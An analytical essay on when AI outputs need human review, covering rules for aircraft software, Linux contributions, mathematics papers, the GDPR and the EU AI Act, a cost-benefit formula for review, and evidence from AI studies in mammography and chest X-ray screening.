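Programmers don't need a licence to write most software, which is partly why StrongDM can forbid human review of its AI agents' code. Aircraft software is an exception. American and European regulators accept a 2011 standard called DO-178C, which grades programs by how much harm their failure could do. At Level A, where a failure could cause a crash, a manufacturer has to meet 71 objectives.

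Under these objectives, every part of the source code must correspond to a written requirement, and reviewers compare the two. Tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If a program deploys a brake when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, the tests must show that changing either condition alone can change whether the brake deploys. For 30 of the objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must verify it, although a suitable tool can sometimes do this instead.

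DO-178C predates AI coding systems, but its general rule for tools covers them. If a tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, the manufacturer must either verify that output in the usual way or qualify the tool, which means proving in detail that it works as specified. Qualifying a large language model would be extremely difficult because nobody can write a full specification of what it does, so in practice AI-written flight software needs the same checks as any other.

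These checks require some understanding, since somebody has to be able to say what each part of the code is for. But a reviewer could confirm that a function calculates the right rate of descent without being able to explain the mathematics behind it.

Linux, the operating system kernel that runs most web servers and all Android phones, relies on contributions from thousands of people. Its rules require anyone who submits AI-written code to review all of it and take full responsibility for it. AI agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line that every change needs, because only a person can make the legal statement it represents.

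That statement certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence, not that the code works. A separate "Reviewed-by" line means that somebody has examined the change and believes it is sound, but the reviewer does not guarantee that it will work.

Linux maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, are also allowed, but not required, to ask for a fuller explanation of machine-generated code to make sure the submitter fully understands how it works. This is one of the few explicit tests of understanding in any profession's rules. It takes little effort, because a maintainer who asks two or three good questions can learn a lot about whether the submitter has thought the change through.

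### Mathematics

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026, places responsibility for an AI-assisted paper "exclusively with the human authors". This covers the correctness of the arguments and results, and the completeness and accuracy of citations. Lean can largely verify correctness, but it can't verify whether AI output uses someone's idea without credit. Authors should include a section disclosing the tools they used, and say so explicitly if they can't trace where an idea came from. Reviewers who use AI should say how they used it.

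The declaration doesn't recommend that authors read every line of a machine's proof or be able to explain it. Its closest provision is a list of standards that mathematical organizations "might" adopt, which includes human descriptions of the central arguments. This is surprising because the drafters count understanding among the values of mathematics and warn that automation could cause a permanent loss of it. An author could probably publish a correct, properly credited, machine-checked proof that she couldn't explain and still comply with the recommendations for individuals.

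The declaration's modest wording may have helped it attract very different supporters. It had 37 verified signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*, and now has more than 4,400. They include Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who does mathematics without AI and avoids reading AI-generated text. One of the drafters, Bartosz Naskręcki, later used AI to help write his long account of the Riemann proof.

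Publication rules are similar. arXiv, the site where most mathematicians post their papers before a journal accepts them, announced in 2023 that authors take full responsibility for a paper's contents however they produced them. Authors must report significant use of text-generating AI and can't list it as an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, took the same position that year, on the grounds that a program can't take responsibility for a paper. These policies keep the older norm, described by AGMAI, that authors are responsible for their work, but they omit its requirement that authors understand their argument.

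Some mathematicians object more strongly. The Association for Human Mathematics published a protest questioning whether work like that announced by OpenAI in September should count as an advance for the discipline. According to ENTER.CO, other researchers dismissed this as a profession protecting its own interests. If an advance must increase people's understanding, the protesters have a point about any paper that nobody has yet learned from. But it seems too strict to deny that a theorem is an advance when mathematicians can already use it.

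### Rules that cut across professions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

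European data protection authorities have advised that a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee just approves whatever the computer recommends. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, so a bank can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign the refusal.

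In September 2026, California banned employers from firing people on an AI system's decision alone. Employers could use the same dodge there, and how much the ban protects workers will depend on what a manager has to do before a dismissal counts as her own decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias, overrule them and stop them. The Act sets no general rule for how much those people must read, because oversight has to suit the risk and the setting. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some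 exceptions for policing and border control. This might have helped the man arrested in Detroit, provided that the two people judged the match independently.

The EU had planned to apply these duties to many systems from August 2026 but postponed them shortly beforehand. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

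### Why few rules require understanding

| | Who must read the output, and how closely | Who answers for it | Must anyone understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US court filings** | The lawyer reviews the analysis and citations | The lawyer | Only what the tool can and can't do |
| **English court filings** | The lawyer checks research against authoritative sources | The lawyer, and to some extent the firm's leaders | Not explicitly |
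| **Diabetic eye screening** | Nobody, if the result is negative | Unsettled | No |
| **Normal chest X-rays** | Nobody | A practitioner, under EU radiation rules | No |
| **Aircraft software, Level A** | Reviewers compare the code with written requirements | The manufacturer | What each part is for |
| **Linux** | The submitter reviews all AI-written code | The submitter | If a maintainer asks |
| **Mathematics papers** | Not specified | The human authors | Suggested but not required |
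| **Decisions under the GDPR** | A reviewer considers all the relevant data | The organization that makes the decision | Somebody must be able to explain it |
| **High-risk systems under the AI Act** | Depends on the risk | The developer and the organization using it | The system's abilities and limits |

A rule that makes a person responsible is the easiest kind to write, and it doesn't go out of date when the tools improve. It also lets people adjust their effort. A lawyer who answers for a brief can spend an hour on a doubtful argument and a few seconds on a routine date. A rule that fixed the amount of reading would waste her time on some documents and be too lax for others.

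The person responsible for a mistake suffers only part of the harm it causes. A lawyer who misreads a housing statute risks a reprimand or a fine, while her client may lose a home. She may also have no control over how many documents her firm expects her to sign in a day. The English judges insist that senior lawyers answer for their colleagues' habits, which deals with part of this problem, and other professions could easily do the same.

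Understanding is harder to write into a rule because a signature can't prove it. Hills's tests would work, but someone who knows the subject has to ask the questions and judge the answers. Where rules mention understanding, they mostly mean knowing the tool's limits. That helps people decide when to distrust a result, but it doesn't explain why a particular result holds.

The strongest legal demand for an explanation comes from a dispute over a phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as poor. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitled her to an intelligible account of how the assessment used her data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. A patient in the EU could make a similar demand if a risk score effectively decided her treatment. The hospital would then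 need someone who could tell her which facts about her raised the score, though not necessarily why those facts make the illness more likely.

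## How to choose which outputs need a human

If accuracy is all that matters, someone who is free to decide how closely to check an output can weigh the benefits of a review against the time and money it would take. Other reasons to involve a person, such as a patient's right to hear why a program rated her risk as high, have little to do with accuracy.

### When a review pays for itself

For accuracy alone, a review is worth doing if

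*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

Here *p* is the chance that the output is still wrong after any machine checks, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *k* is the cost of the review. *L* should include losses to customers or patients, and *k* should include the harm a reviewer does by changing correct outputs.

As a made-up example, suppose 2% of an AI system's outputs are wrong, reviewers catch half of the errors, each error that gets through costs £400, and a review costs £10. A review then saves 0.02 × 0.5 × £400 = £4 on average, so reviewing every output would cost more than it saves.

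Now suppose that a risk score can pick out a tenth of the outputs that are wrong 12% of the time. Reviewing one of these is worth 0.12 × 0.5 × £400 = £24. In every thousand outputs, this tenth contains 12 of the 20 errors. The other 900 outputs contain 8, so reviewing one of them is worth only £1.78. For a thousand outputs, the totals are:

| Who reviews what | Cost of reviews | Errors that get through | Total cost |
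|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews anything | £0 | 20 | £8,000 |
| People review everything | £10,000 | 10 | £14,000 |
| People review the riskiest tenth | £1,000 | 14 | £6,600 |

Selective review is the cheapest, but it lets through four more errors than full review. Catching those four would take another 900 reviews and cost £2,250 per error, so full review makes sense only if an error does at least that much harm.

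Wrong corrections can cancel the benefit of review. If a reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs, and each mistake also costs £400, she does about £3.92 of harm per review. That is almost as much as the £4 she saves, so reviewing everything would barely help even if her time were free. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a study of 50,000 women in the NHS, found examples of wrong corrections. When radiologists settled disagreements about whom to recall for more tests, they rightly overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women who later turned out to have cancer.

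The three terms on the left of the formula aren't independent. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so reviewers would probably catch more than half of the errors in the riskiest tenth and fewer than half in the rest. If so, the true gap is wider than the one between £24 and £1.78. All this depends on the risk score, so somebody also has to review some of the outputs it rates as safe.

### What a clean sample can show

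An organization that doesn't know the error rate *p* can estimate it by checking a random sample of outputs. The chance that *n* outputs are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if a sample of *n* outputs contains no errors, the organization can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. For example, if 300 sampled outputs contain no errors, the rate is probably below 1%.

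This isn't much help when a single error could be disastrous. If the loss is £1 million, and a reviewer still costs £10 and catches half of the errors, skipping review makes sense only if

*p* × 0.5 × £1,000,000 < £10

or *p* is below 1 in 50,000. Showing this takes about 150,000 clean samples, which would cost £1.5 million to check at £10 each. Even then, the people checking the sample must notice every error. If they notice only half, they need 300,000.

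The 95% is a convention, and someone willing to act on a best guess could check fewer samples. If every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after *n* clean samples is 1/(*n* + 2), so about 50,000 clean samples would be enough. Few organizations will check even that many, and they may have to start again when the developer updates the model.

Spot-checks are much better at revealing a large rise in the error rate. If the rate rises from 0.1% to 2%, a random sample of 1,000 outputs will contain 20 errors on average instead of 1. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) recommend random checks partly because a medical AI system can become less accurate when a hospital's patients or equipment change.

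Limiting the loss from an error is often easier than proving that errors are extremely rare. If a company stops its AI system from paying out more than £1,000 without approval, the most it can lose on one payment falls from £1 million to £1,000. Skipping review of the smaller payments then makes sense if fewer than 2% are wrong, and a sample of 150 with no errors is enough to show that.

### Choosing which mammograms get a second reader

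In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to the usual double reading or to reading with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

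The AI system scored each mammogram in its group from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the others. The system also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists turned these marks on only after they had examined the mammogram themselves.

Radiologists using AI did 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the group without it. They found more cancers (338 compared with 262) and had almost the same number of false alarms (772 compared with 765). The researchers showed them the AI's scores so that they would expect cancer more often in high-scoring images and look harder. The radiologists still used their own judgment. The system rated about 1% of the mammograms as extra-high risk, and they were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but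 they recalled only 38.9% of them.

The final results, from January 2026, concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The difference could easily be chance, although the article's headline, which announces fewer missed cancers, is correct about the count. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI didn't increase interval cancers by more than 20%.

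Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355), a statistically significant difference. The AI group had 76 more detected cancers but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra ones probably wouldn't have shown up within two years. Some would have appeared later, when they were harder to treat, and others might never have caused any trouble. Somewhat reassuringly, AI didn't increase detection of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are among the most likely to be harmless.

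MASAI is good evidence that many mammograms don't need a second reader, but a radiologist read every image, so it can't show that any could go unread. The AI also marked the images, so the extra cancers may be due to its marks and not to its choice of which images got two readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone detected cancer about as well as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). Radiologists still discussed the cases that the AI flagged before deciding whom to recall.

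### Chest X-rays that no radiologist would read

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, estimated what would happen if no radiologist read the chest X-rays that AI cleared as normal. They ran a commercial tool on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals and compared its results with the judgement of three specialists. The tool cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, including 1 of the 617 critical ones. It therefore identified 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% for the hospitals' own reports.

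But the *p* in the formula is the chance that a cleared X-ray is abnormal. The tool cleared 130 X-rays, and 10 of them (7.7%) were abnormal. That rate is high because 72% of all the patients had something abnormal. Nine of the ten mistakes weren't critical, so the average loss may have been fairly small. A radiologist would probably have missed some of the ten too.

When few patients are ill, an AI can miss many abnormal X-rays and still be right about nearly all the X-rays it clears. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies, including an Indian one with just over a million X-rays. The AI in that study missed 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal X-rays, or a third. Yet only one in a thousand of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal, because abnormalities were so rare. A hospital that looked only at sensitivity would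 prefer the Danish tool, although the X-rays that tool cleared were far more likely to be abnormal. To decide whether a radiologist should review the cleared X-rays, the hospital would also need to know how much harm the missed abnormalities do and how many of them the radiologist would catch.

Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use. The largest study in their review done under real working conditions, which shares the review's lead author, covers 575,549 X-rays and reports a sensitivity of 99.9% with no false alarms. These results are hard to accept because the study counts 45% of the X-rays as abnormal, while the usual range given in the review is 1% to 20%. The study may have counted as abnormal every X-ray that the AI didn't clear, which would make the sensitivity look much better than it was.

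Hospitals can also choose how cautious the AI should be. In a second Danish study, from 2024, a tool set to miss 0.1% of X-rays with notable findings cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* When set to miss 2%, it cleared 52.7%. Under the formula, a hospital would loosen the setting until having a radiologist check the next X-ray to be cleared would be worth the cost.

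However, human and machine errors may not be equally harmful. In the same study, when the AI was set to about the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, it made critical misses in 2.2% of cases and the radiologists in 1.1%, according to HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest x ray*. Plesner thinks the AI's mistakes were more serious because radiologists consider the patient's situation. An AI system that works alone therefore has to miss fewer abnormalities than radiologists do to be equally safe.

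AI can also choose which human reports need a second look. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 X-rays with the radiologists' reports and flagged 5,289 for review. The hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35 important missed findings, mostly lung nodules. That is one per 151 reviews, or about £1,500 each if a review costs £10, which could well be worth paying for a nodule that turns out to be an early cancer. The count excludes anything radiologists missed in the 19,815 reports the software didn't flag.

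### Reasons the formula leaves out

A person may be entitled to reasons and an appeal even if a review would rarely change the decision. The formula also uses averages, which can hide errors that mostly affect one group. Nash and colleagues mention studies in which AI was less sensitive for patients from ethnic minorities. An appeal gives someone in such a group a chance to show that the average doesn't apply to her.

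People's wishes also matter. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology, but only 5% supported AI working alone. They propose labelling AI-generated reports and letting patients opt out. But if most of those who don't support AI working alone opted out, the hospital would save very little work.

It makes sense to require approval before an irreversible action, even if the estimated risk is low. Such an action can cause a large loss (*L*), and the loss is harder to estimate because people may never have seen one like it. When people can undo a mistake, they can let the system act, correct its errors and learn how often it makes them. But if a program deletes the only copy of a hospital's records, a spot-check the following week is too late.

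Reviewing also teaches the reviewer. Nash and colleagues say that recognizing a normal X-ray with confidence is an important skill and sometimes harder than spotting disease. They worry that trainees who see fewer normal X-rays will learn more slowly, and that experienced radiologists may become less sure of what normal looks like. In the invented example, a low-risk review saves £1.78 and costs £10, so it would be worthwhile if it gave a trainee at least £8.22 worth of practice. But trainees can often practise on old images whose correct answers are known, so the need for practice is a better reason to keep a teaching collection than to have people read every new image.

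Finally, other work may depend on a result. Suppose one of the low-risk outputs is code that a thousand programs will use, and an error in it would cost each of them £400. The benefit of reviewing it rises from £1.78 to about £1,780. *L* could include this, but often nobody knows in advance which results will become important. It is sensible to review a result again once many others depend on it, as a software company could do when a hundredth program starts using the same code.

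### Four duties

When people ask for a human in the loop, they may want any of four things:

- *Approve*: go through an output before it takes effect, with the power to stop it.
- *Spot-check*: examine a random sample to find out how often the process goes wrong.
- *Explain*: tell somebody why a particular result holds, and answer her questions about it.
- *Answer for*: correct mistakes, compensate people for them and accept any penalty.

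The formula mainly helps with approval. Spot-checks are useful even when approving every output would be a waste of time, because they show whether *p* is still low. Somebody should answer for every output, whether or not anyone has read it. Explanations matter most when a person is entitled to one or wants to build on the result. Different people can have these duties, and one reasonable way to divide them is:

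| | Approve | Spot-check | Explain | Answer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal brief** | The lawyer, every time | A senior colleague | The lawyer | The lawyer and the firm's leaders |
| **Scan** | A radiologist, at least above a certain risk | A radiologist, for scans that AI cleared | The patient's doctor | The hospital and the manufacturer |
| **Code change** | An engineer, if the change is risky or hard to undo | An engineer from another team | Someone who would have to repair the code | The company, through a named manager |
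| **Theorem** | A specialist, for the statement and any unchecked proof | Specialists, for a large collection | Mathematicians, starting with the most widely used results | Whoever publishes it |

A lawyer should approve every brief because errors are costly and fairly cheap to find. If AI misdescribes 3% of the cases it cites, a lawyer who reads the case notices 80% of the time, and each misdescription costs the client £5,000 on average, then reading a cited case saves the client an average of 0.03 × 0.8 × £5,000 = £120. Spot-checking a single brief isn't enough, because a lawyer who checks five of its twenty citations and finds them correct still knows very little about the other fifteen.

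For scans, the Swedish trial supports approval by one radiologist instead of two. Nash and colleagues say that UK radiation rules require a human to sign each report, so British hospitals can't yet do without a radiologist for chest X-rays. If the rules change, hospitals and manufacturers will have to agree beforehand who pays for missed diseases. Manufacturers' instructions typically make the health professional responsible, which makes little sense if no professional has seen the image. The patient's doctor would still have to explain what a normal result means. For example, Nash and colleagues say that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal.

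Code changes vary too much for one rule. If an AI system changes the colour of a button, automated tests are probably enough, since anyone can change it back in a minute. If it writes a script that permanently deletes old customer accounts, an engineer should approve the script before it runs. The team also needs someone who can explain any code that other programs depend on, because that person may have to repair it quickly when the AI system is unavailable or keeps suggesting the same wrong fix.

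If the checker and axioms are sound, a person can approve a formally checked theorem by reading only its statement and any new definitions. If software hasn't checked the proof, a specialist should read it before other people rely on it. OpenAI's October collection is too large for specialists to read every unformalized paper quickly, but they could read a random sample of 60. At 30 hours each, that would take 1,800 hours, or about a year of one person's work. If they found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the unformalized papers had errors of the kind they can detect. That would be useful to someone deciding whether to look for ideas in the collection. It is much too weak a guarantee for a theorem that hundreds of other results will depend on, so somebody should read that theorem's proof in full or formalize it.
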